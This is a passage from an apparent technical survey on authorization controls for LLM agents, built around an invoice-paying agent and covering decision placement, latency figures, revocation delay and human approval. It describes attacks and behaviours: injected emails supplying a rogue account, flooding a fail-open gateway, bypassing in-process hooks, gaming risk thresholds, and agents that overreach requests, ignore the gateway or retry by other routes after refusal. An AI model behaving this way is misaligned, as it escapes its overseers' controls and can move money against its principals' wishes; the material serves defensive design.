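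A sound decision can still lose its meaning on the way to the service that carries it out. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that permits sending a summary to Alice, which the system turns into a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. They state the condition for avoiding this as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

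Applied to invoice 4711, the symbols mean the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for invoice 4711 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | The approved policy | Pay 1,200 euros to A-100 for invoice 4711 |
| M(P) | The credentials and enforcement rules that implement P | A token with the single permission "may pay" |
| E(M(P)) | Every effect those controls allow | Transfers to A-100, to A-999 or to any other account |
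| α | A mapping from actual effects to the terms of the policy | Turns a request to the bank into "pay this amount to this account for this invoice" |
| ⟦P⟧ | The set of effects that P permits | The one payment to A-100 |
| ⊆ | "Is contained in" | Every effect on the left must also be on the right |

The token fails this test because it allows a transfer to A-999, which P does not permit. It fails even if the agent never makes that transfer, so a log of correct payments does not prove that the translation is safe.

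The company could fix the translation by adding the invoice, amount and account to the token in a structured field, as OAuth's rich authorization requests allow. The bank tool would then have to enforce all three. The company could instead keep the general token and have the gateway check the account. The gateway's rule would then be part of M(P), and the effects would again match the policy, as long as no process could use the token at the bank without going through the gateway.

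An error in α can hide the same problem. If the company's description of the transfer tool records the supplier's name but not the account, transfers to A-100 and A-999 both become "pay the supplier", and the forbidden transfer appears to satisfy the policy. Zhou and Zhang suggest *effect contracts*, which describe everything a tool operation may read, send or change, including who receives the data. Someone has to update these contracts whenever the tool changes.

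Software can check the condition only if the policy and the tool descriptions are in a language simple enough to analyse, α includes every possible effect, and the runtime blocks routes around the controls. If the policy also limits the total for a task, the check must cover sequences of actions.

The condition also sets only an upper limit on what a token permits. A token that permits nothing satisfies it, but then no supplier gets paid. The condition also doesn't test whether P is what Maria wanted.

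### Fixed rules and model judgement

A fixed rule can compare two account numbers, but it is poorly suited to judging whether a reply to a supplier reveals too much about a competitor's prices. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate reasoning engine for such questions. The engine's decision would depend on who is asking, their relationship to the agent, the setting, the purpose of the request, and any legal or social norms. It could allow or refuse the request, or shorten, redact or rephrase the answer.

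One example used to support model judgement is a request for a summary of a quarterly financial report. A senior manager receives the detailed figures, and a junior analyst receives an overview without client names. This is weak support, because a rule based on the two employees' roles could choose between the versions. A model would be more useful for writing the shorter summary.

Li and colleagues want their engine to combine a language model's grasp of context with formal rules that an auditor can check. They argue for separating the engine from the agent's main model, which an attacker may have manipulated. But they also say that only deep integration with the agent can provide the speed and quality of reasoning that real-time use requires. They do not resolve this tension, and they report no experiments.

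The networking proposal by Tran and colleagues uses both methods. A router in the program that runs beside each agent sorts requests by type of action, sensitivity of the resource and risk. It sends clear cases to an engine with fixed rules, such as access lists and rate limits. Requests that depend on purpose or context go to a semantic engine, which uses the user's intent, the task and the agent's recent actions to decide whether to allow, deny, modify or escalate them.

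Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies so that the semantic engine approves something it should refuse. For example, the supplier's email could say that the supplier's bank has merged with another. They also consider how to build an accurate router an open question. If the router sent the payment only to the semantic engine, a persuasive explanation might be enough to get A-999 approved.

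This proposal is a reference design without measurements, so neither paper shows how often a model would judge such requests correctly. The closest figure is ceLLMate's accuracy of over 94% on the easier task of selecting policies without reading web pages. A similar error rate would be too high for payments.

A safer arrangement is to apply the fixed rules to every request and let the model only add restrictions. For invoice 4711, the rules can check the amount and the account without a model. For a reply to the supplier, the rules can fix the recipient, and the model can check the text for other suppliers' prices and block the reply or refer it to Maria if it finds any. Any prices the model misses will reach only the recipient that the rules allowed.

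## Where the policy decision runs

A company can write its policy in one place and still have many machines evaluate it. If the finance department maintains the 2,000-euro payment ceiling in a single source, the payment sub-agent should get the same answer from a server in another country as from a small program on its own machine, provided that both have the current policy and the same facts.

That condition is hard to meet because where a policy is evaluated affects which facts are available, how soon changes arrive, how long each decision takes, and how much work stops in an outage. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats governance and execution as logically separate parts of an agent system, which may share one process or run as services on different machines. It includes no measurements to help a company choose between these arrangements.

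### Precedents from network control

Network engineers faced the same choice with routers. *The COPS (Common Open Policy Service) Protocol* (Durham, Boyle and colleagues, 2000) describes a router that queries a policy server about whether to accept a bandwidth reservation. The router is the enforcement point and the server is the decision point. They keep a connection open, and the server stores the requests it has approved, so it can later change an approval without waiting for another query. In Maria's company, such a server could withdraw an agent's permission at the gateway as soon as the finance department decided to.

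*COPS Usage for Policy Provisioning (COPS-PR)* (Chan, Seligson and colleagues, 2001) describes the other mode, in which the server sends policy to the router in advance and the router applies it on its own. According to *COPS-PR*, the server responds to the router's requests in the first mode but chooses when to send policy in the second. The RFC Editor now lists COPS-PR as "Historic", so a company would borrow the idea rather than the protocol.

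Tran and colleagues also draw on SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007), two designs for company networks. In SANE, a logically central server makes every access decision, and the switches only enforce the capabilities it issues. Ethane uses a central controller to manage all of a network's simple switches. Its designers argued that a policy is effective only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point.

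SANE both sets policy and makes decisions centrally, whereas Tran and colleagues centralize only the policy. Their control plane writes and distributes the rules, and the sidecar, a companion process beside each agent, makes the decisions while agents run.

Sending policy in advance is harder for payments than for network connections. The rule that an account must match the supplier register may stay the same for years, but the register can change several times a day. A program that evaluates the rule locally needs an up-to-date copy of the register or has to look up each account over the network, in which case local evaluation saves little time.

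### Four places to evaluate the rule

| Placement | Facts available | Isolation from the agent | Added delay | Effect of a failure | When a policy change takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote central service | Company records and totals across agents; local facts only if the agent's side sends them | Separate machine | A network trip for every decision | All agents lose their decisions | At the next decision |
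| Shared gateway | Calls from every agent that uses it, with arguments | Separate machine | Little, because the call passes through it anyway | The tools behind it stop | At the next decision if it holds the policy itself, otherwise after a refresh |
| Local companion process | One agent's traffic and local labels; copies of company records | Separate process on the same machine | No network trip | One agent stops | After a refresh |
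| Library inside the agent | The task, the plan and the whole context | None | A function call | One agent stops | After a refresh or restart |

The table assumes that nobody caches decisions and that the gateway doesn't need to query any other service. If the gateway has to query the staff directory and the order system for every payment, each decision takes longer and depends on both systems being available.

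Local evaluation works poorly for limits that several agents share. Suppose two copies of the payment sub-agent have a joint budget of 10,000 euros a day. If each copy has its own companion process with its own running total, together they can spend 20,000. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a related problem in a gateway that accepts each signed user message only once. If copies of the gateway keep separate lists of accepted messages, an attacker can resend an old message to a copy that has no record of it. The copies therefore need a shared store, which brings back a central component.

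If the policy decision runs in a library instead, the code can easily trace an account number to an email, but it has to query another service to get the amount the other agents have spent.

### What the latency figures include

The Open Agent Passport is a specification for checking each tool call against a signed record of the agent's permissions and limits. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a version in which a hook in the agent's program pauses the call and asks a cloud service for a decision. The service checks that the passport is active and covers this type of action, applies the policy's rules to the arguments, and signs its answer.

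Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the reference implementation, sent 1,000 requests to each of several configurations. The cloud service took a median of about 53 milliseconds per request, including about 20 to look up the passport, 15 to evaluate the policy, 10 to sign the answer and 8 to handle the web request. Uchibeke timed the requests only at the edge of Cloudflare's network, where the service is hosted, so the median excludes travel time between the agent and the service.

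Kodathala reports 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds for his own system, aiAuthZ, and compares this directly with the 53 milliseconds, although the two figures cover different work. aiAuthZ evaluates policy locally at the gateway, which runs on a different machine from the agent.

| | Open Agent Passport | aiAuthZ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported time | 53 ms (median) | 0.006 to 0.030 ms |
| Where the check ran | Cloud service | Gateway |
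| Work included | Passport lookup, policy evaluation, public-key signature, web request | Policy evaluation, two encrypted database writes |
| Trip between agent and checker | Not included | Not included |

The aiAuthZ figure also seems very low for the work it is supposed to include. A database write is unlikely to reach a disk in six microseconds, so the test probably kept the writes in memory or deferred them. The comparison still suggests that applying a few rules takes very little time and that the surrounding steps cause most of the delay.

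Moving a policy decision closer to the agent doesn't make it faster if the local setup is slow to start. The Open Agent Passport's local mode avoids the network but took a median of 174 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the cloud service, because of the overhead of running a separate Python process.

*ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) shows the effect of distance more clearly. The system it describes lets MySQL and PostgreSQL databases call an outside server running Cedar when the database's own permissions refuse a request. The paper reports tests with artificial delays between MySQL and the Cedar server. With 50 milliseconds of added delay, a query took about 56 milliseconds, and with 500 it took about 508. The rest of the query took 5 to 8 milliseconds whatever the delay.

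An agent often has to wait for one tool's result before it can choose the next call, so these delays add up. The table illustrates the total delay for 40 calls in sequence, assuming network trips of 2 and 30 milliseconds.

| Check | Time per call | Time for 40 calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aiAuthZ, processing only | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | 0.24 to 1.2 ms |
| aiAuthZ at 0.030 ms, with a 2 ms trip | 2.03 ms | 81 ms |
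| Open Agent Passport cloud service, processing only | 53 ms | 2.12 s |
| Open Agent Passport cloud service, with a 30 ms trip | 83 ms | 3.32 s |
| Open Agent Passport local mode | 174 ms | 6.96 s |

For most agents, even three seconds would matter little. Model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so an agent that calls its model before every tool call would spend at least 44 seconds on 40 steps. The cloud service's 2.12 seconds would add less than 5% to that. The invoice agent could therefore request a remote decision for each payment with little added delay, as long as the service was working normally.

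### A decision service under load

Yelisetty and colleagues also tested the Cedar server under overload by sending it between 100 and 3,200 requests per second. The server and the databases ran in containers on one eight-core machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Requests per second | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99% of answers arrived in under 15 ms |
| 1,200 | The median rose to 1,044 ms, with no failures |
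| Above 1,400 | 10.5% of requests failed, and the slowest successful ones took about 22 to 25 s |

A 20% increase in load slowed a fast decision service to about a second per response. At that rate, 40 sequential calls would wait a total of about 42 seconds for decisions.

Above 1,400 requests, the median time fell sharply because many requests failed within milliseconds instead of waiting in the queue. An operator watching only the median would have thought the service was recovering. The failure rate and the times of the slowest successful requests are better warning signs.

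The problem occurred because the server ran out of connections, not because it had too many policies. A decision took about 1.6 milliseconds with either ten or 10,000 policies. Yelisetty and colleagues suggest putting several servers behind a load balancer. A company that does this has to keep the servers' policies in sync, since a server that has not yet received a change will return outdated decisions.

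The databases did much better in ordinary use. On a standard test of business transactions, throughput fell by 3.9% for MySQL and 1.3% for PostgreSQL. In a separate test of single MySQL queries, authorization added about 0.06 milliseconds. The Cedar server took about 0.48 milliseconds to answer even with a single policy, so the database probably got most of its answers from a cache of recent decisions.

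These results come from databases. An agent usually makes far fewer calls per second than a busy database, but a company with thousands of agents could reach the same limits. If each agent made one call every five seconds, 6,000 agents would produce the 1,200 requests per second at which the median rose above a second.

### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Caching decisions reduces the load on the decision service, but a cached decision can be out of date. The *revocation delay* is the time from when a permission is withdrawn until every enforcement point has stopped accepting it.

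Suppose the gateway evaluates a local copy of the policy, refreshes it every 30 seconds and caches each decision for 10 seconds. The finance department withdraws the invoice agent's permission to read orders one second after a refresh. The sequence could then be as follows.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 09:05:00 | The gateway refreshes its copy |
| 09:05:01 | The finance department withdraws the permission |
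| 09:05:29 | The agent reads an order; the gateway allows it under the old copy and caches the answer |
| 09:05:30 | The gateway receives the new policy |
| 09:05:38 | The agent reads the same order again; the gateway finds the cached answer and allows it |
| 09:05:39 | The cached answer expires |

The permission survives for 38 seconds. In the worst case, the withdrawal comes immediately after one refresh and the last outdated decision immediately before the next, so the delay is

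30 s + 10 s = 40 s.

If the gateway clears its cache whenever it receives a new policy, the limit falls to 30 seconds. ARCADE does this for PostgreSQL by recording the time of the latest reset and ignoring every cached decision made before it, so it doesn't have to search for the affected entries.

Suppose the agent has a five-minute token, and the authorization server checks the agent's status only when it renews the token. If the finance department suspends the agent just after a renewal, the token keeps working for almost 300 seconds. If suspensions come at random times, the average delay is 150 seconds. An agent that opened one supplier record per second could read up to 40 records after its suspension in the first example and 300 in the second.

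Both calculations are illustrative and assume no failures. Each failed refresh adds 30 seconds to the first delay, unless the gateway refuses to use a copy older than a maximum age. A cached decision can also outlast a token if the gateway doesn't limit the decision's lifetime to the token's remaining life.

Caching works poorly for payments even when nobody has withdrawn a permission. A gateway finds a stored decision by its key, and ARCADE's key for MySQL consists of the user, the resource, the action and the time. If a gateway used a similar key to store agent-0143's permit to pay invoice 4711 to account A-100, the permit would also cover a later request to pay that invoice to A-999. Adding the amount and account to the key would prevent this, but the stored decision would then apply only to a second, identical payment, which the company doesn't want to make.

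A central service can shorten the delay by sending a notice of each change instead of waiting for the next refresh. When a policy changes in ARCADE, the Cedar server sends every database a request to clear its cache and waits for them all to confirm. If any database doesn't confirm, the server cancels the whole change by default.

This keeps the databases consistent, but it is a poor rule for withdrawing permissions. If one gateway were unreachable, the finance department could not suspend an agent at any of the others. A better rule would apply the withdrawal immediately at every gateway that can be reached and let the unreachable gateway's copy expire. ARCADE has a similar optional setting, which allows some caches to be out of date for a limited time.

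### Failing open and failing closed

When the decision service doesn't answer, an enforcement point that *fails open* allows the action, and one that *fails closed* refuses it. The Open Agent Passport fails closed by default. Operators can set it to fail open during development or migration, and the log records this choice.

If the gateway fails open, it allows actions when the decision service fails, so an attacker can bypass the policy check by causing an outage. In the Cedar load test, about one request in ten failed above 1,400 requests per second. A gateway that failed open would have allowed all of those actions unchecked, so an attacker who wanted to pay A-999 would only have to flood the decision service and keep trying. A gateway that waits two seconds and then allows the payment has the same problem, because the attacker only has to delay the answer past the timeout.

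ARCADE fails closed because it consults Cedar only after the database has refused a request. If Cedar then fails to respond, the refusal stands. Yelisetty and colleagues tested this by cutting and slowing the connection, sending malformed replies, and stopping or overloading the server, and none of these failures granted access. Requests that the database's own permissions allow still go through during a Cedar outage.

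The drawback for agents is that the central server cannot revoke access that the database grants directly. If the order database had granted the invoice agent read access itself, suspending the agent in Cedar would not stop those reads. A company that copied this design would have to limit its local grants and revoke them separately.

Refusing every action while the decision service is down can also do harm. If the invoice agent has scheduled a payment by mistake, the company will still want to cancel it. The company can allow actions that only prevent or delay a transfer, as long as the tool that performs them cannot do anything else. Other payments can wait or go back to Maria.

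### Local reads and central payments

A company can evaluate low-risk actions locally and require a new decision from the central policy service for actions that could do serious harm. For the invoice agent, the settings might be:

| Action | Where the decision runs | If the central service is unreachable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read an order | Local policy copy, refreshed every 30 seconds | Continue until the copy is two minutes old, then refuse |
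| Pay an invoice | Central service, without a cache | Refuse |
| Cancel a scheduled payment | Local policy copy | Allow |

The time saved depends on how many calls need the central service. If 36 of the 40 calls are reads and four are payments, the agent waits about 213 milliseconds for decisions instead of 2.12 seconds. This estimate uses aiAuthZ's upper figure for the reads and the Open Agent Passport's median for the payments, and leaves out network trips. More importantly, a suspension takes effect at the next payment, though reads may continue for a short time.

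In COPS, the closest precedent, a router may have a local decision point, but it has to report each decision to the central server and accept the server's decision as final. If the connection fails, the router makes its own decisions and may keep using the server's earlier ones for a limited time. When the connection returns, it reports what it admitted while disconnected.

Deciding from a local copy when the gateway loses its connection is reasonable for bandwidth, because the server can cancel a reservation afterwards. It would be a mistake for payments, because an attacker who could cut the connection would get a decision from an outdated copy, and the company might not recover the money.

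As with approvals, the division should depend on an action's effect, so every action that moves money should go to the central service, however small the amount. Tran and colleagues' proposed router does not make this division, because both of its engines run in the companion process.

Even a decision made at the time of the request can be wrong if it relies on outdated data. If the central service copies the supplier register only once a night, it may approve a payment to an account that the company blocked that morning.

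### If an attacker controls the agent's machine

Whether a local decision survives an attack depends on how much the attacker controls. The table compares three levels of control. In the last column, the gateway itself holds the bank key and calls the bank.

| The attacker controls | Library in the agent | Companion process | Remote service with a hook in the agent | Gateway that holds the bank key |
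| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text the model reads | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| The agent's process | Fails | Works if the process has no other route out | Fails | Works |
| The whole machine | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works, but the attacker can use the agent's permissions |

A deceived model does not defeat a local check, because software outside the model still applies the rule. Uchibeke's company runs a public contest in which people try to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 under a restrictive policy. Because the restrictive policy gave the agent no permissions and a limit of zero dollars, the contest shows that nobody got past the check by talking to the model, but it provides little evidence of how well a usable policy would separate good payments from bad ones.

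An attacker who can run code in the agent's process can skip or rewrite a policy library that runs there. Making the decision remotely doesn't prevent this if the hook that enforces it runs in the agent's process, as AgentGuard's client does, because the attacker can bypass the hook. Uchibeke excludes this case by assuming that the agent's program is sound. Kodathala argues that a permission check inside a compromised process is itself compromised, so he puts his gateway on another machine.

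Putting the decision on another machine does not ensure that the agent's program will request it or obey it. Kodathala tested two agent programs with the gateway connected but their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on. The model used those tools and never used the gateway, even though nobody had broken into the machine. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a decision and relies on the agent's program to obey it.

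Kodathala therefore recommends removing routes that bypass the gateway. A checking program looks for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's, and a stricter setup lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. The strongest measure is to make the gateway the credential broker, so an attacker on the agent's machine finds no bank key to use elsewhere.

Even then, the attacker can send requests in the agent's name. aiAuthZ ties each tool call to the latest message that a user has signed, which stops a stranger in a shared channel from claiming to be the owner. But a program on the agent's machine can attach the user's latest signed message to its own calls while that message is still valid. The gateway then has to rely on its rules about each call's arguments.

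Kodathala tested one such rule, a list of known payees, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. The rule blocked all seven calls the attacks induced. It also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered the completion rate without attacks from 100% to 80% for both models.

At Maria's company, the payment rule at the gateway would still refuse a transfer to A-999, but it would not stop the attacker from reading every order and email that the invoice agent is permitted to read. To stop this, the finance department would have to suspend the agent, and the attacker could keep reading until the revocation delay had passed.

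## When the policy decision is made

The company can settle some conditions on a payment months before the invoice arrives. For example, the payment sub-agent never needs to read the mailbox. Other conditions can change within a minute, such as whether somebody has already paid invoice 4711. The table shows which decisions belong to each of four moments.

| Moment | What the company knows | What it can settle | What has to wait |
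| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deployment | The agent's tools, owner and rules | Fixed ceilings, forbidden tools | Which invoices arrive |
| Start of a task | Maria's request and her current limit | The grant for this task | What the documents contain |
| Each action | The exact amount and account, current records, earlier actions | Whether this call may go ahead | Whether the bank completes it |
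| While a payment is pending | What the gateway has sent, and any reply | Whether to cancel or retry | The outcome, until the bank reports it |

### Before deployment

Before the invoice agent goes live, a reviewer has to compare each tool with the agent's purpose and confirm that the head of accounts accepts responsibility for it. Surapani and colleagues offer eight questions for such a review and want the company to answer each with evidence, such as a policy, a log excerpt or a test result. The questions below are adapted to the invoice agent.

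| Question | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Does the system trace every consequential action to a named person? | A log entry that links a transfer to Maria |
| Can a reviewer read the sub-agent's grant and see that it is narrower than the invoice agent's? | The two grants side by side |
| After the agent has read untrusted text, does a payment face a check that reading alone would not? | A test in which an email supplies A-999 |
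| Does revoking a task stop pending calls as well as new ones? | A test that suspends the agent while a transfer is waiting |
| Does any authorization depend on the model describing its intent truthfully? | A list of the facts in each request, with the source of each |
| Can a non-expert tell from an approval prompt what they are allowing? | A trial with clerks from another department |
| Can Maria contest a finished payment, and does the log show what led to it? | A log that records where the account number came from |
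| Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task requires, and does anything limit this? | The rule against using outside services after reading the price list |

Surapani and colleagues believe most deployments fall short on the questions about the model's stated intent and about combinations of tools. They base this on a review of published work, not a survey of companies.

The company also needs a set of test requests, each with its correct answer, to run after every change to a rule or tool. A payment of 1,200 euros to A-100 should pass, and the same payment to A-999 should fail. A payment of 2,001 euros should fail even if it matches an order. The set should include many legitimate payments, because tests made up only of attacks would not detect a rule that refuses everything. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave out the rate of wrongly refused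 requests.

Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of. A policy analyser instead treats the amount, the account and the other inputs as unknowns, and searches for any combination that would break a stated limit. If Allow(*r*) means that the rule permits request *r*, the analyser looks for a payment above 2,000 euros by trying to satisfy

∃*r*: Allow(*r*) ∧ amount(*r*) > 2000.

An SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, can do this because the payment rule consists of simple comparisons. The rule as written in Cedar compares the amount with the clerk's grant limit, which the decision point looks up at the time of payment. The solver would find a case that the author may not have expected, in which somebody enters a limit of 3,000 euros by mistake and a payment of 2,500 euros passes.

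The company can close this gap by adding the condition `context.amount <= 2000`. The search then finds nothing, which proves that the rule never permits a single payment above 2,000 euros, whatever the model proposes or the other systems return. The larger payments that Maria confirms would need a separate rule.

No analysis can prove in advance that the money will reach the supplier, because a clerk may enter A-999 in the supplier register next month. The proof about the ceiling covers only payments that go through the gateway. According to Surapani and colleagues, delegation has a similar limit, because software can check that a grant exists and expires but not that it expresses what the user wanted.

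### The start of a task

When Maria tells the agent to settle the invoices due this week, the company can give it permission for that task instead of a general permission to pay. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that agents start with no permissions and that any they receive last only as long as the task, or for a fixed time if task-based limits aren't feasible.

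A narrow grant is useful even when nobody is attacking the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners had worked with agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. An agent with standing permission to pay invoices, when asked to pay this week's, might also pay next week's because they are in the same folder.

The company can start with the limited exploration that Zhou and Zhang suggest, and treat any access beyond the current grant as a separate request. For Maria's task, the stages might be:

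| Stage | What the agent may do | When the stage ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration | Read the mailbox, the orders and the supplier accounts | The agent submits a list of invoices to pay |
| Payment | Pay the listed invoices, up to their total | The agent has paid them, or the day is over |
| Extension, if needed | Send one unreadable scan to the hosted service | The service returns the text |

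Ordinary software should create the payment grant after comparing the agent's list with the order system. Maria has already asked for the due invoices to be paid, so she doesn't have to approve this step, but she does have to approve the extension because it goes beyond her request.

Exploration is also risky because the agent reads untrusted emails and confidential orders. It should have no way to send data out of the company at this stage. Otherwise an instruction in an email could make it leak data even before it has permission to pay.

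### Each action

A grant that was right when it was issued may be wrong ten minutes later. Another sub-agent may have paid the invoice, Maria may have marked it as disputed, or a clerk may have blocked the supplier's account. The token remains valid in each case because it records only the original permission. The decision point therefore has to check the current status of the invoice and the supplier's account before every payment.

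The decision can also depend on the agent's earlier actions. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that gives each request a risk score based partly on the agent's recent history. By default, a transfer involving a non-sensitive resource starts with 35 points. The score rises by 15 once the agent has made three similar requests within five minutes, and by another 20 once it has made more than ten within a minute. The system approves requests with up to 39 points, refers those with 40 to 69 to a person, and denies the rest. After three denials within ten minutes, it temporarily blocks the agent.

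In the main test, one agent sent 500 identical transfer requests, each acceptable by itself.

| Requests | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 35 | Approved |
| 3 to 10 | 50 | Referred to a person |
| 11 to 13 | 70 | Denied |
| 14 to 500 | Not needed | Blocked |

The same scoring without history approved all 500, which follows from the design, since a rule with no memory cannot count. Fernandez tested his own system on artificial requests, all with the same timestamp, so the result doesn't show how well the scores would separate an attack from a busy day. In another of his tests, Open Policy Agent also denied the excess requests when the surrounding program supplied a count, but that program had to keep the count correct, which Agent Control Protocol does itself.

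An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's requests together. After 11 harmless reads, it denied a sensitive transfer that it would otherwise have referred to a person. The current version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, operation and resource.

The effect of this change on the invoice agent depends on what counts as a resource. If the resource is the company's bank account, the third payment within five minutes is referred to Maria, even on an ordinary Friday. If each invoice is a separate resource, no payment counts as a repeat, so the agent can make any number of them. Fernandez also demonstrates that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can keep every request below the thresholds.

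The system also counts each agent's requests separately. In a test with stricter thresholds, several agents used the same resource, and each got two transfers approved before the system intervened, so *N* agents got 2*N* transfers approved. A limit shared by several agents needs a different mechanism.

### Two sub-agents and one limit

Suppose invoices 4711 and 4713 are both due, each for 1,200 euros, but Maria's department has only 1,200 euros left this week. She tells the invoice agent to pay whichever one it can match to an order first. The agent gives the invoices to two payment sub-agents, A and B, each with a valid grant for 1,200 euros. Both find a match at about the same time and request a payment.

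If the gateway checks the remaining budget, releases the payment and only then subtracts the amount, it may approve both requests against the same 1,200 euros. The company then pays 2,400 euros, even though neither sub-agent exceeds its own grant.

To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang recommend an *atomic reservation*, which checks the budget and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. Let *L* be the limit for the task, *S* the amount spent and *R* the amount reserved. A request for amount *a* succeeds only if

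*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*,

and the system adds *a* to *R* before it considers any other request. A database can do both in a single command:

```
UPDATE task_budget
SET    reserved = reserved + 1200
WHERE  task = 'T-88'
  AND  spent + reserved + 1200 <= task_limit;
```

If the command changes a row, the gateway releases the payment. If it changes none, the gateway refuses.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
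| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task begins | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| A reserves 1,200 euros | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| B requests 1,200 euros, and the gateway refuses | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| The bank confirms A's payment | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

If the bank had rejected A's payment instead, the reserved money would have become available again and B could have used it.

If the connection times out after the gateway has sent A's payment, the company doesn't know whether the bank made the transfer. If it releases the reserved 1,200 euros, B may pay as well, and the total may reach 2,400. If it never releases them, it may pay neither supplier. The company should keep the money reserved until it has queried the bank about the original payment or received a record of the outcome.

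Retrying A's payment is safe only if the bank recognizes it as the same payment. Every attempt therefore needs the same operation identifier, which the host program must supply because MCP gives a repeated call a new identifier. The retry can use the existing reservation. Even with the same operation identifier, the bank may ignore the duplicate without reporting whether the first attempt succeeded.

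Zhou and Zhang point out that agents make retries harder to handle. An ordinary program repeats the same request after a timeout, but a model may change its plan. It might split the payment into two transfers of 600 euros or switch to another payment tool, and the bank would treat these as new payments. The reservation still stops them, as long as every tool that can move money draws on the same budget.

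### What revocation can still stop

If the finance department suspends the invoice agent during the task, the effect depends on how far A's payment has progressed.

| Stage of the payment | Effect of the suspension |
| --- | --- |
| A has not requested it yet | The gateway refuses the request |
| The gateway has reserved the money but not sent the payment | The gateway drops the payment and releases the money |
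| The bank has received it | Only the bank can stop it, if it still accepts a cancellation |
| The connection has timed out | The gateway blocks a retry, but the first attempt may have succeeded |
| The bank has completed it | The company can only ask for the money back |

A suspension stops a payment that the gateway is still holding only if the gateway checks again before sending it. If a transfer is approved on Tuesday and scheduled for Friday, the gateway should repeat the whole decision on Friday, because the approval may no longer be valid. If the bank holds the scheduled transfer instead, someone has to cancel it there.

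Revocation does even less to protect data the agent has already read. It stops the agent from opening more supplier records, but those it has already opened may remain in the model's context or in a file, and nobody can recall a delivered email.

Surapani and colleagues describe a test that a company could run. A user allows an agent to query a database for an hour but revokes the permission after 45 minutes. Queries before then should succeed, and a query at minute 50 should fail even if the agent kept a copy of its credentials. The test should also include a query that is already running when the user revokes the permission.

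### When to ask a person

Surapani and colleagues would allow low-risk reads but log them, and have a server check medium-risk operations. They would require the owner to approve again only for actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

Asking Maria to approve every routine invoice is stricter than necessary. If the amount matches the order and the account matches the register, she would only repeat the gateway's comparison. Her approval is more valuable when she may have information that the company's systems lack, or when a mistake would be serious. Examples are a large payment, the first payment to a new account, and any request for wider access.

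The company should write these triggers into its software. Microsoft warns against letting the model decide when to involve a person, because a malicious instruction could stop it from doing so. The gateway also should not skip an approval based on the agent's claim that a call came from the user, since *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) finds such claims unreliable.

People also stop reading prompts if they receive too many. NIST calls this *consent fatigue* and compares it to attacks that send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Actions ran with automatic approval in 80 of these, in some cases because the user had switched off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough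 information. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what the script will do.

Standing rules written by users may reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review the actions, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

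The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action and 14.5 points lower than with model review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they often approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time to set up the rules.

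ConLeash, a program that handles consent for MCP tools, instead builds the rules from the user's approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent searching for pricing data. The user can allow searches in one folder, and ConLeash asks again only if the agent tries to search elsewhere. On the researchers' own benchmark, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded an earlier approval. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded an approval. Of the 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to the alternative, but this does not show that they would refuse a harmful request.

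A user can also approve a whole plan at once. Maria could approve a list of three payments, with the amount and account for each, and the gateway would prompt her again only if a payment differed from the list. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans give users more information than the single commands they are asked to approve in most products.

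In *Approve What, Exactly?*, agents averaged only 0.75 approval prompts per task while completing all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, but simulated users answered the prompts. The paper models fatigue by making each prompt increase the chance that the user approves the next one. Under that assumption, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter.

The gateway should also limit repeated requests by allowing only one pending request at a time and locking the agent out after several refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that practitioners found agents looking for another route after a refusal, so an approver who refuses a payment might soon receive a slightly different request for the same payment. These limits give an attacker fewer chances, but the approver could still approve a request that should be refused.

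### Fixed limits and run-time decisions

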